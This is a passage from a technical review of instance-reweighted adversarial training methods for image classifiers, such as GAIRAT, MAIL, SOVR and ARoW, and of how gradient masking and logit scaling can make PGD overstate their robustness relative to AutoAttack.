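GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum over the batch. Suppose that in a batch of ten, PGD breaks three images after two steps and fails on the other seven. With $\lambda=0$, each of the three hard images counts 3.33 times as much as in standard adversarial training, and each easy one counts 0.00015 times as much, so GAIRAT almost removes the easy images from the update.

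Zhang, Zhu and colleagues treat the number of PGD steps times the step size as an approximate distance to the boundary. This can hold only for the first few steps, because with steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel value reaches the limit after four steps in one direction. Larger counts measure how long PGD searched inside the allowed range, which depends on the attack as well as the image.

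Early in training the boundary is not yet informative, so GAIRAT begins with a burn-in period in which all weights are 1. The burn-in lasted 60 of 120 epochs in the main experiment. Shorter burn-in periods gave higher robust accuracy under PGD-20 and slightly lower clean accuracy.

In a ResNet-18, GAIRAT reduced the robust error on test images but increased it on training images. This fits the robust overfitting explanation better than the capacity argument, because a worse overall fit to the perturbed training images looks more like regularisation than a better use of capacity.

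### The claimed gains shrink under a slightly stronger attack

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20 and with an attack they call PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts. They trained with each method five times and reported medians. The table gives results for the best checkpoints, in percent. The first two rows use a WideResNet-32-10 and the last two a WideResNet-34-10.

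| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ | Drop between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 0.68 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 2.20 |
| TRADES | 84.88 | 56.43 | 54.33 | 2.10 |
| GAIR-TRADES | 86.99 | 63.32 | 56.77 | 6.55 |

GAIRAT's lead over standard adversarial training falls from 5.9 points under PGD-20 to 4.3 under PGD+. GAIR-TRADES, which adds the weights to TRADES, leads TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20 but only 2.4 under PGD+. PGD+ is PGD on cross-entropy with more steps and restarts, so a fall of 6.55 points suggests that a different kind of attack could find many more adversarial examples.

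GAIR-TRADES applies the weights to the cross-entropy on clean images and leaves the KL penalty unweighted. Its large gain under PGD-20 therefore came from almost ignoring the clean loss of images that withstand the attack. Replacing the factor $1-p_y$ in MART's KL penalty with GAIRAT's weights made little difference.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks. In their ResNet-18 experiments, the CW attack lowered the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training to around 40%. They attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, which they considered a common flaw of defences without a proof. But standard adversarial training has the same mismatch, and in later comparisons it lost far less accuracy than GAIRAT when the attack changed. An attack that rescales GAIRAT's logits also lowers its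 accuracy much more than PGD does (discussed below).

The AutoAttack result in "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" is for a variant, GAIR-RST, which trains on 500,000 extra unlabelled images. GAIR-RST uses the weights to balance the KL penalties on two perturbed versions of each image, one from PGD and one from the CW attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the method without the weights.

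### MAIL replaces the step count with a margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticized GAIRAT's step count because it depends on the path of the attack. In one example, 50 steps of PGD failed to make the model misclassify an image because the loss stopped rising at about the 14th step, so GAIRAT would have treated the image as very safe. PGD with momentum and an adjusted step size caused a misclassification of the same image at the 15th step.

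The count is also coarse. With ten steps it can take only eleven values, and an image first misclassified at the tenth step gets the same count as one that is never misclassified. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the group with the maximum count still contained vulnerable images, to which GAIRAT gave very little weight.

Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), computes a probabilistic margin from the network's output on the perturbed image:

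$$\mathrm{PM}=q_y-\max_{k\neq y}q_k$$

Here $q$ is the vector of class probabilities, as in the MART loss. The margin runs from −1, for an image that the network classifies wrongly with full confidence, to 1. It varies continuously and depends only on where the attack ended, though a weak attack can still end in the wrong place. The weight before normalisation is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

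where $\beta$ sets the margin at which the weight is one half and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls around it. As in GAIRAT, all weights are 1 during a burn-in period, here the first 74 of 100 epochs.

MAIL has one version for standard adversarial training (MAIL-AT) and one for TRADES (MAIL-TRADES), in which the weight multiplies the KL penalty. Wang, Liu and colleagues used $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$ for MAIL-AT but $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$ for MAIL-TRADES. These settings produce very different weights. Suppose the model misclassifies a hard image after two PGD steps, and the final probabilities are 0.25 for the correct class and 0.65 for the most likely wrong class, a margin of −0.4. Suppose it classifies an easy image correctly through all ten steps, with final probabilities of 0.88 and 0.08, a margin of 0.8.

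| Scheme | Weight of the hard image | Weight of the easy image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, $\lambda=0$ | 0.998 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
| MAIL-AT | 0.269 | 0.000002 | 119,000 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 0.690 | 0.168 | 4 |

MAIL-AT nearly discards the easy image, as GAIRAT does, while MAIL-TRADES only turns its penalty down. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each method and reported these averages, in percent:

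| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MART | 82.28 | 53.50 | 51.59 | 48.40 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

The continuous margin fixes much of GAIRAT's weakness, as MAIL-AT scores almost 11 points higher than GAIRAT under AutoAttack. But MAIL-AT still scores slightly below standard adversarial training, so the weights did not improve robustness there. MAIL-TRADES is 2.5 points more robust than TRADES but 2.2 points less accurate on clean examples. On a WideResNet-32-10, the robustness gain shrinks to 0.5 points, about the size of the variation between runs, while clean accuracy is still 2.4 points lower.

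The gentle weights thus did better than the steep ones, but the comparison does not isolate steepness because MAIL-TRADES also trains on the clean cross-entropy of every image at full weight. In the same experiments, GAIR-TRADES, which also keeps the KL penalty but puts steep weights on the clean loss, scored 44.40% under AutoAttack, 3.7 points below plain TRADES.

### Weights for a selective attacker, and weights that a network learns

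*Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used the probabilistic margin as a weight before MAIL did, multiplying each image's loss by $e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}}$. With $\alpha=2$, the hard image above gets a weight of 2.23 and the easy one 0.20, a ratio of 11. The paper calls the weights learnable because they change as the network trains, but the formula is fixed and $\alpha$ is set by hand.

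Zeng and colleagues had a different aim from GAIRAT's. Robust accuracy counts every test image equally, but a real attacker could concentrate on the images that are easiest to break, so the team also measured accuracy with the test images weighted by vulnerability. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 scored 53.38% under ordinary PGD-20 and 19.78% against a strongly selective attacker. Adding the team's training weights to TRADES raised these figures to 54.10% and 23.62%. The 0.7-point gain is small, and the 3.8-point gain is hard to interpret because the test weights come from the margins of the network under test, so the two networks face different mixtures of images.

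In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) replaced the fixed formula for weighting examples with a second, very small network. Their method, BiLAW, gives this network the differences between the correct class's probability and that of every other class, because they found that attacks often end in a class other than the closest competing one.

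1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure the adversarial loss of the trial classifier on held-out images, and change the small network so that this loss would be lower.
3. Recompute the weights and make the real update.

Holtz and colleagues reported gains of up to 6% in clean accuracy and 5% in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over TRADES and other reweighting methods. These are the largest differences across the comparisons, so typical gains were probably smaller.

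### SOVR changes the loss on important images

In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) investigated why steep weights fail under AutoAttack by examining the logit margins of perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. After standard adversarial training, the margins formed two peaks, one for easy images with large margins and one for difficult images with margins near zero. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL and similar methods, the margins formed a single sharp peak near zero. The weights had shrunk the margins of the easy images without enlarging those of the difficult ones.

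A small logit margin makes an image vulnerable only if the logits change quickly near it. The doubled linear classifier in the first section had twice the logit margin but was no more robust. Kanai and colleagues therefore also used the gradients of the logits to estimate the share of images that could change class within the perturbation limit. This share was higher for most of the reweighting methods than for standard adversarial training.

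A simplified model shows why larger weights help so little. Suppose training could move the ten logits of one image directly, starting from zero. Under cross-entropy with weight $w$, the logit margin after a long training time $t$ is roughly $\log(10wt)$, so multiplying the weight by ten adds only 2.3 to the margin.

Kanai and colleagues proposed using a different loss for important images, the one-versus-the-rest loss:

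$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

The one-versus-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, pushing the correct logit up and every wrong logit down. In the simplified model, the correct logit grows like $\log(wt)$ and each wrong one falls like $-\log(wt)$, so the margin grows like $2\log(wt)$. The margin eventually becomes twice as large as under cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured ratio was 1.87.

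Their method, SOVR, ranks the perturbed images in each batch by logit margin. It applies the new loss, multiplied by a constant, to the images with the smallest margins and plain cross-entropy to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy was highest when 40% of the images received the new loss, with a constant of 0.4. Applying the new loss to every image increased overfitting. A variant, TSOVR, applies SOVR to clean images and adds the KL penalty from TRADES.

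Kanai and colleagues trained every method three times and tested it with AutoAttack. The figures are averages in percent.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.6 | 48.0 | 85.6 | 51.9 |
| MART | 78.3 | 46.9 | 81.5 | 50.4 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7 | 37.7 | 83.0 | 41.8 |
| MAIL | 79.5 | 39.6 | 82.2 | 43.3 |
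| SOVR | 81.9 | 49.4 | 85.0 | 53.1 |
| TRADES | 82.5 | 48.8 | 84.2 | 52.9 |
| TSOVR | 81.4 | 49.8 | 83.1 | 53.3 |

SOVR beats GAIRAT and MAIL by about ten points and MART by 2.5 to 2.7. It beats standard adversarial training by 1.4 points on the smaller network and 1.2 on the larger one, with similar clean accuracy. It beats TRADES by only 0.6 and 0.2 points, and Kanai and colleagues call the two methods comparable. They also tuned the share of images and the constant separately for each dataset and network, which could explain some of these small differences.

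The MAIL row shows MAIL-AT, the cross-entropy version. It does much worse here than in the experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues, where it was within a point of standard adversarial training. The two groups used different training settings, so MAIL-AT may be sensitive to those settings. The comparison does not include MAIL-TRADES, which its inventors recommend as the default.

SOVR also did better in stronger training setups. With a million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 60.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 60.1% for TRADES and 59.3% for standard adversarial training.

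### ARoW weights the penalty by vulnerability

Yang and colleagues used weights for a different purpose. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), starts from the TRADES split into natural and boundary error. In a boundary error, some wrong class has overtaken the correct one, so the correct class's probability on the perturbed image is below one half (or exactly half, in a tie). Adding this condition to the bound therefore loses no boundary errors:

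$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(h(x)\neq y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(h(x)\neq h(\hat{x}))\cdot\mathbb{1}(q_y<\tfrac12)\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a perturbed image, within the limit, whose prediction differs from that of the clean image, if such an image exists. With two classes, the two sides of the bound are equal. With more classes, the bound can exceed the true error because an image that goes from one wrong class to another counts twice, as it does in MART's risk.

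ARoW then replaces the indicators with smooth quantities. The condition $q_y<\tfrac12$ becomes $2(1-q_y)$, which is never smaller than the indicator, and the loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{LS}}\big(p,y\big)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1-q_y)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. As in MART, the KL divergence does not bound the indicator it replaces, so the final loss does not bound the robust error, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

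MART weights its penalty by $1-p_y$ on the clean image and computes its classification loss on the perturbed image. ARoW computes its weight on the perturbed image, so only its weight follows distance to the boundary. The two weights differ most on a correctly classified image near the boundary. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 under attack, MART gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 and ARoW gives it 0.7.

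The main comparison used $\lambda=3$, so ARoW multiplied the KL divergence by $6(1-q_y)$. TRADES uses 6 for every image, so ARoW's factor is never larger, and for the easy image above, with $q_y=0.88$, it is only 0.72. In absolute terms, ARoW relaxes the penalty on robust images without increasing it on vulnerable ones.

Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method, averaging the network's parameters over late epochs to limit robust overfitting. The results are in percent.

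| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

Under AutoAttack, ARoW leads TRADES by 0.8 points and MART by 3.3, and it has the highest clean accuracy in the table. Part of its advantage over TRADES comes from label smoothing. ARoW led by 0.5 points under AutoAttack and 1.3 in clean accuracy when both methods used label smoothing, and by 0.7 and 1.0 when neither did. The weight itself therefore seems to help modestly.

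The gains came mostly from vulnerable images. Yang and colleagues sorted the test images by the probability that a network with standard adversarial training assigned to the correct class under attack. Among images with a probability below 0.7, the ARoW network correctly classified 161 more than the TRADES network under a ten-step PGD attack. Above 0.7 the difference was only 5 images, so the weaker penalty on robust images did not reduce their robustness. Accuracy on the worst class under the same attack rose from 27.1% to 31.1%.

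They also derived another bound, which led them to weight the penalty by $p_y$, the opposite of MART's weight. This method beat MART by a large margin and performed almost as well as ARoW. MART's weighting may therefore be worse than uniform weighting, although the methods also differ in their classification loss.

With 500,000 additional images, ARoW no longer beat its closest competitor, HAT, scoring 60.91% under AutoAttack compared with HAT's 60.96%. HAT is a variant of TRADES that adds extra training images to keep margins from growing too large.

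An AI system has since arrived at ARoW's weight on its own terms. *MLS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve machine-learning methods, and an agent running the model Qwen 3.6 Plus proposed the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+(1-q_y)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,y)+6(1-q_y)\,\mathrm{KL}$$

This loss is TRADES with ARoW's factor on the penalty, plus a weighted cross-entropy on the perturbed image. It helped on the harder datasets but made training unstable on MNIST.

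### Newer methods and a test of the premise

Recent work has moved away from weighting cross-entropy by distance to the boundary. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) applies weights to distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a robust teacher. Moderate emphasis on clean images raised clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, but too much greatly reduced accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack.

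Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, adjust each image's training target according to its background. They build on the method of Dong and colleagues described earlier, in which the target is the model's prediction on an image perturbed to lower its loss. These predictions rely too heavily on backgrounds, so a small predictor estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads, and the method removes more of the background's influence from the target when it misleads. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than baselines with the same networks and training schedules on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

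In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the idea behind GAIRAT and MAIL. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the correctly classified training images that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could cause the model to misclassify. They lowered the perturbation limit for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the 0.8/255 limit improved clean accuracy. When they did the same to the remaining correctly classified images, robust accuracy fell sharply.

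Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that changing either the perturbations or the weights of images near the boundary matters little. Their method, RAAT, gives these images a small fixed perturbation and adds a term that makes the network's predictions change smoothly between perturbed images. They compared it with four standard baselines and 14 other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using three types of network, and report a better combination of clean and robust accuracy. This counts against the idea that images near the boundary matter most for robustness, since weakening the attack on them should then have done harm.

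The experiment varied only the perturbations, so it is weaker evidence about weights than about perturbations. A limit of 0.8/255 also selects a narrow band of images, whereas GAIRAT gives a large weight to any image that PGD breaks within a few steps of 2/255. Images outside the band probably far outnumber those in it, so group size may explain some of the difference between the two results.

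## Why can a standard attack overstate the robustness of these models?

In tests by Kanai and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT classified 62.0% of the test images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack but only 37.7% under AutoAttack, with both attacks limited to perturbations of 8/255. At least 24 of every 100 test images therefore had an adversarial example that PGD did not find. PGD searches by following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can vanish or point in an unhelpful direction even when an adversarial example exists within the allowed distance.

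### The gradient that PGD follows

For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The two forms are equal because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. In the second form, each bracket is the direction in which wrong class $i$ gains on the correct class, weighted by class $i$'s current probability. PGD follows the sum of these weighted directions.

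When $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0 and the gradient almost vanishes. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which turns a probability below about $10^{-45}$ into exactly zero. If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD does not move. Problems begin well before that, when the correct logit leads by about 17. At that point $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, so the term with $p_y-1$ drops out of the first form while the others remain.

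How close $p_y$ comes to 1 depends on the scale of the logits. As with the doubled linear classifier in the first section, multiplying all logits by a positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, and therefore the true robustness too. But it changes the softmax probabilities, which changes the path that PGD takes.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a logit of 1.0, the strongest wrong class 0.8 and each of the other eight 0.3. For simplicity, let the image consist of a single pixel value. Raising it by the full perturbation limit adds 0.3 to the logit of the strongest wrong class and subtracts 0.3 from each of the other eight, and lowering it does the reverse. The correct logit stays at 1.0. An adversarial example exists, since raising the pixel value brings the strongest wrong class to 1.1. Starting from the unchanged image, PGD does the following:

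| Logits multiplied by | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Other eight together | PGD's move | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.686 | Lowers the pixel value | Fails |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.118 | 0.006 | Raises the pixel value | Succeeds |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None | Fails |

At the original scale, the eight weak classes together outweigh the strong wrong class in the sum. Their logits rise when the pixel value falls, so PGD lowers it, but the logits only reach 0.6 and PGD misses the adversarial example. With logits ten times as large, the strong wrong class dominates the sum and PGD finds the adversarial example. With logits a thousand times as large, the gradient is exactly zero.

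Croce and Hein found that large logits made almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient zero in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Their improved PGD attack on cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%, whereas AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

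The same failure can appear by accident. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ordinary ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They divided the logits by a constant, called the temperature, during training but not at test time. With a temperature of 1, accuracy under PGD-20 was 0%. With temperatures of 30 or more, it was 91% to 94%, while accuracy under a CW attack was 35% to 43%. Gradient masking is a likelier explanation than the gain in robustness that the paper reports, because a network trained with divided logits can produce very large ones. Without the division at test time, these large logits push the probabilities to 0 and 1.

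Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe a similar effect in language models. They found that an attacker can remove the apparent robustness by adjusting the temperature at test time, and they urge researchers to include this adjustment in their evaluations.

### Attack losses that do not depend on the scale

The CW loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids the softmax. Its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, and in the example above it raises the pixel value at all three scales. But its value still grows with the logits, so Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. They proposed dividing by another difference of logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

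$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither. In the example, the loss is −0.2/0.7, or −0.29, at every scale. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. On 43 networks, attacks with the CW loss were up to 21 points worse than those with DLR and never more than 5 points better.

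Both losses follow whichever wrong class is currently strongest, and this may not be the class that the attack can reach. Suppose the strongest wrong class trails by 0.2 and can gain at most 0.1 within the limit, while another trails by 0.5 and can gain 0.6. An attack that pursues the strongest class fails, although the image has an adversarial example. The targeted version of DLR therefore aims at one chosen class $t$ at a time:

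$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The targeted loss uses a different denominator because the original would keep the loss at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and $t$ ranked third. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover all the wrong classes. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starts. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The four extra runs may explain some of this advantage, but the gap was unusually large for the published MMA network, whose accuracy was 50.26% under the untargeted runs and 41.74% under the targeted runs.

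In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the scale in another way. They multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and showed that its accuracy under PGD changed markedly. Their attack, SI-PGD, replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the network's internal feature vector and the weight vector of that class, which lies between −1 and 1 however large the logits are.

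A ResNet-18 trained with MART had 57.11% accuracy under PGD, 52.27% under SI-PGD and 48.71% under AutoAttack. Removing the scale closed a little more than half of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, so scale is not the only reason PGD misses adversarial examples.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines attacks that fail for different reasons. The three that use gradients take 100 steps per run.

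- APGD-CE maximises cross-entropy. It is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting at twice epsilon. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way but maximises the targeted DLR loss, with nine target classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, also with nine target classes.
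- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network per image.

Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell short of the best one on the same network. The largest shortfall was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted DLR. On 49 networks from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

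AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that it offers no way to check how close it comes to the worst case. They built other attack ensembles and tested them on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the largest budget, the ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 under the l-infinity norm. The researchers scored each attack over a range of perturbation sizes, so this result does not show how much accuracy would fall at 8/255.

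### The re-evaluation of GAIRAT

Within months of GAIRAT's publication, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues tested it with a logit-scaling attack (*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, 2021). This is ordinary PGD, except that the attacker multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax while computing the perturbation. The network then classifies the perturbed image without this scaling.

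The original AutoAttack result was for a model trained with extra images. To rule out their influence, Hitaj and colleagues used the published GAIRAT code to retrain a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 alone. They compared it with standard adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which trains on perturbed images that the network barely misclassifies. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports the figures at normal scale, which are for the end of training.

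| Training | PGD-20, normal scale | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, normal scale | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the attack weaker on the first two networks and much stronger on GAIRAT. When each network is tested with the more damaging version of PGD-20, GAIRAT goes from 7.0 points ahead of standard adversarial training to 2.8 points behind it.

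The conclusion does not rest only on the columns for normal and scaled logits, which come from different papers. Hitaj and colleagues also ran the attack themselves with scaling constants from 0.01 to 100. The attack was strongest with a constant of 1 for standard adversarial training and FAT, and 10 for GAIRAT. The researchers searched only over this constant and had not yet run AutoAttack on the retrained network, so they did not present 43% as its true robustness.

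PGD with 200 small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. More steps maximise the cross-entropy more exactly, but the point with the highest cross-entropy within the limit need not be misclassified. In the single-pixel example, PGD at the original scale lowers the pixel value to the edge of the allowed range, and further steps keep it there. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, and they call the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Random restarts can help when some starting points lie where the gradient leads to an adversarial example. This may be why PGD+, which uses five restarts, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy somewhat.

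### What could make the gradient misleading?

Hitaj and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT's weights cause subtle gradient masking by biasing the network towards some training images. They say that multiplying the logits restores the flow of gradients to the image, and they cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment as showing that larger factors leave fewer zeros in the gradient. But Croce and Hein divided the logits by the factor, so their experiment shows that smaller logits leave fewer zeros. GAIRAT probably has the opposite problem, with logits too small for PGD to concentrate on the strongest wrong class.

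Measurements by Kanai and colleagues fit this explanation. On perturbed CIFAR-10 training images, the average logit margin of a WideResNet-34-10 was 6.96 after standard adversarial training and 0.72 after GAIRAT. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises GAIRAT's average margin to about 7.2, close to the unscaled margin from standard adversarial training. The same scaling raises the average margin from standard adversarial training to about 70, far into the range where rounding distorts the gradient.

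GAIRAT's near-zero weights on easy images plausibly explain the small margins. With equal weights, training would keep widening the correct logit's lead on those images.

Kanai and colleagues also measured the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the pixels. Of the methods they tested, GAIRAT had the smallest gradient and MAIL the second smallest, and they conclude that this is why both resist PGD. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone cannot stop it. The gradient is a sum of terms, one for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. When the margins are small, the wrong classes hold much of the probability, so a small gradient suggests that their terms partly cancel. The attack would then follow the remainder, which may not point toward an adversarial example. Neither group measured this cancellation directly.

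GAIRAT's weights also depend on the attack used to compute them. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the 20% of training images most vulnerable to PGD with the 20% most vulnerable to the CW attack and found that the two sets differed. Weights from PGD can therefore be too low for images that only a different attack would break.

Margin terms could weaken PGD in another way. MART's boosted cross-entropy can raise the weaker wrong classes, as shown earlier, which would spread the remaining probability more evenly and make PGD average over many directions, as at the original scale in the single-pixel example. Kanai and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' finding that GAIRAT and MART produce high-entropy predictions, in which the probability is widely spread. But MART's average logit margin on a ResNet-18 was 3.46, almost the same as the 3.66 of standard adversarial training,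 so small logits cannot explain much in its case. No experiment has isolated the effect of the boosted term on the attack.

MMA training seems to have a different problem. The ResNet-18 that Kanai and colleagues trained with it scored 51.6% under PGD and 51.0% under CW, so avoiding the softmax made little difference. Targeted DLR made the attack much stronger on the published MMA network, which suggests that the highest-scoring wrong class is often not the easiest one for an attack to reach.

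The CW loss alone can also mislead an attack. It is the difference of two logits, and Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020) point out in *Imbalanced Gradients* that the gradient of one can dominate and drive the attack in a poor direction. Their attack first works on the two terms separately. They found this weakness in 6 of 17 defences published since 2018, and their attack lowered the accuracy of those 6 by 2% more than the best single attack did.

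### The logit-scaling attack on other methods

Kanai and colleagues repeated the attack on several methods with constants of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as the constant grew, which suggests that the weakness is common to methods that put steep weights on cross-entropy.

On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, SOVR had the lowest accuracy of all the methods under the logit-scaling attack, though it had the highest under AutoAttack among the methods that emphasise important images. According to the SOVR paper, the other methods resist PGD unusually well, and scaling the logits does not fully remove this advantage. SOVR's accuracy did not consistently fall as the scaling constant grew, and it stayed above its AutoAttack score, so the logit-scaling attack is not a worst-case test either. It can reveal that PGD results are misleading, but it does not rank defences reliably.

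### Why the usual checks can pass

Researchers commonly look for gradient masking by comparing attacks. An attack that uses the network's gradients should do more damage than one that doesn't, and a gradient-free attack such as SPSA should find nothing that PGD missed. Wang and colleagues relied on such checks for MART. Kanai and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18, in percent, show how the comparison works out for four training methods:

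| Training | PGD, 100 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| MART | 54.0 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| MMA | 51.6 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |

The check flags GAIRAT because SPSA, a black-box attack, lowers its accuracy far more than PGD does. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also found GAIRAT weaker under black-box attacks than under 100-step PGD and considered this a possible sign of gradient masking. MMA training passes the check as easily as standard adversarial training, but PGD still overstates the robust accuracy of MMA-trained models by at least 14 points.

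The check against SPSA passes because SPSA is also weak, since it can only estimate the gradient. Both attacks may miss the same images, so their agreement is not evidence of robustness. Square Attack was also weak on the published MMA network, leaving 55.53% accuracy, compared with 50.12% for APGD-CE and 41.74% for targeted DLR.

The result of the check can also depend on how much computation SPSA uses. On the MART network of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, PGD left 57.11% accuracy. The network passes the check when SPSA uses a sample size of 128, which leaves 58.16% accuracy, but fails with 256 (56.20%) and 512 (54.91%).

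SPSA is more useful for comparing networks than for comparing attacks. In Kanai and colleagues' results, MART beats standard adversarial training by 1.5 points under PGD but trails it by 2.6 points under SPSA.

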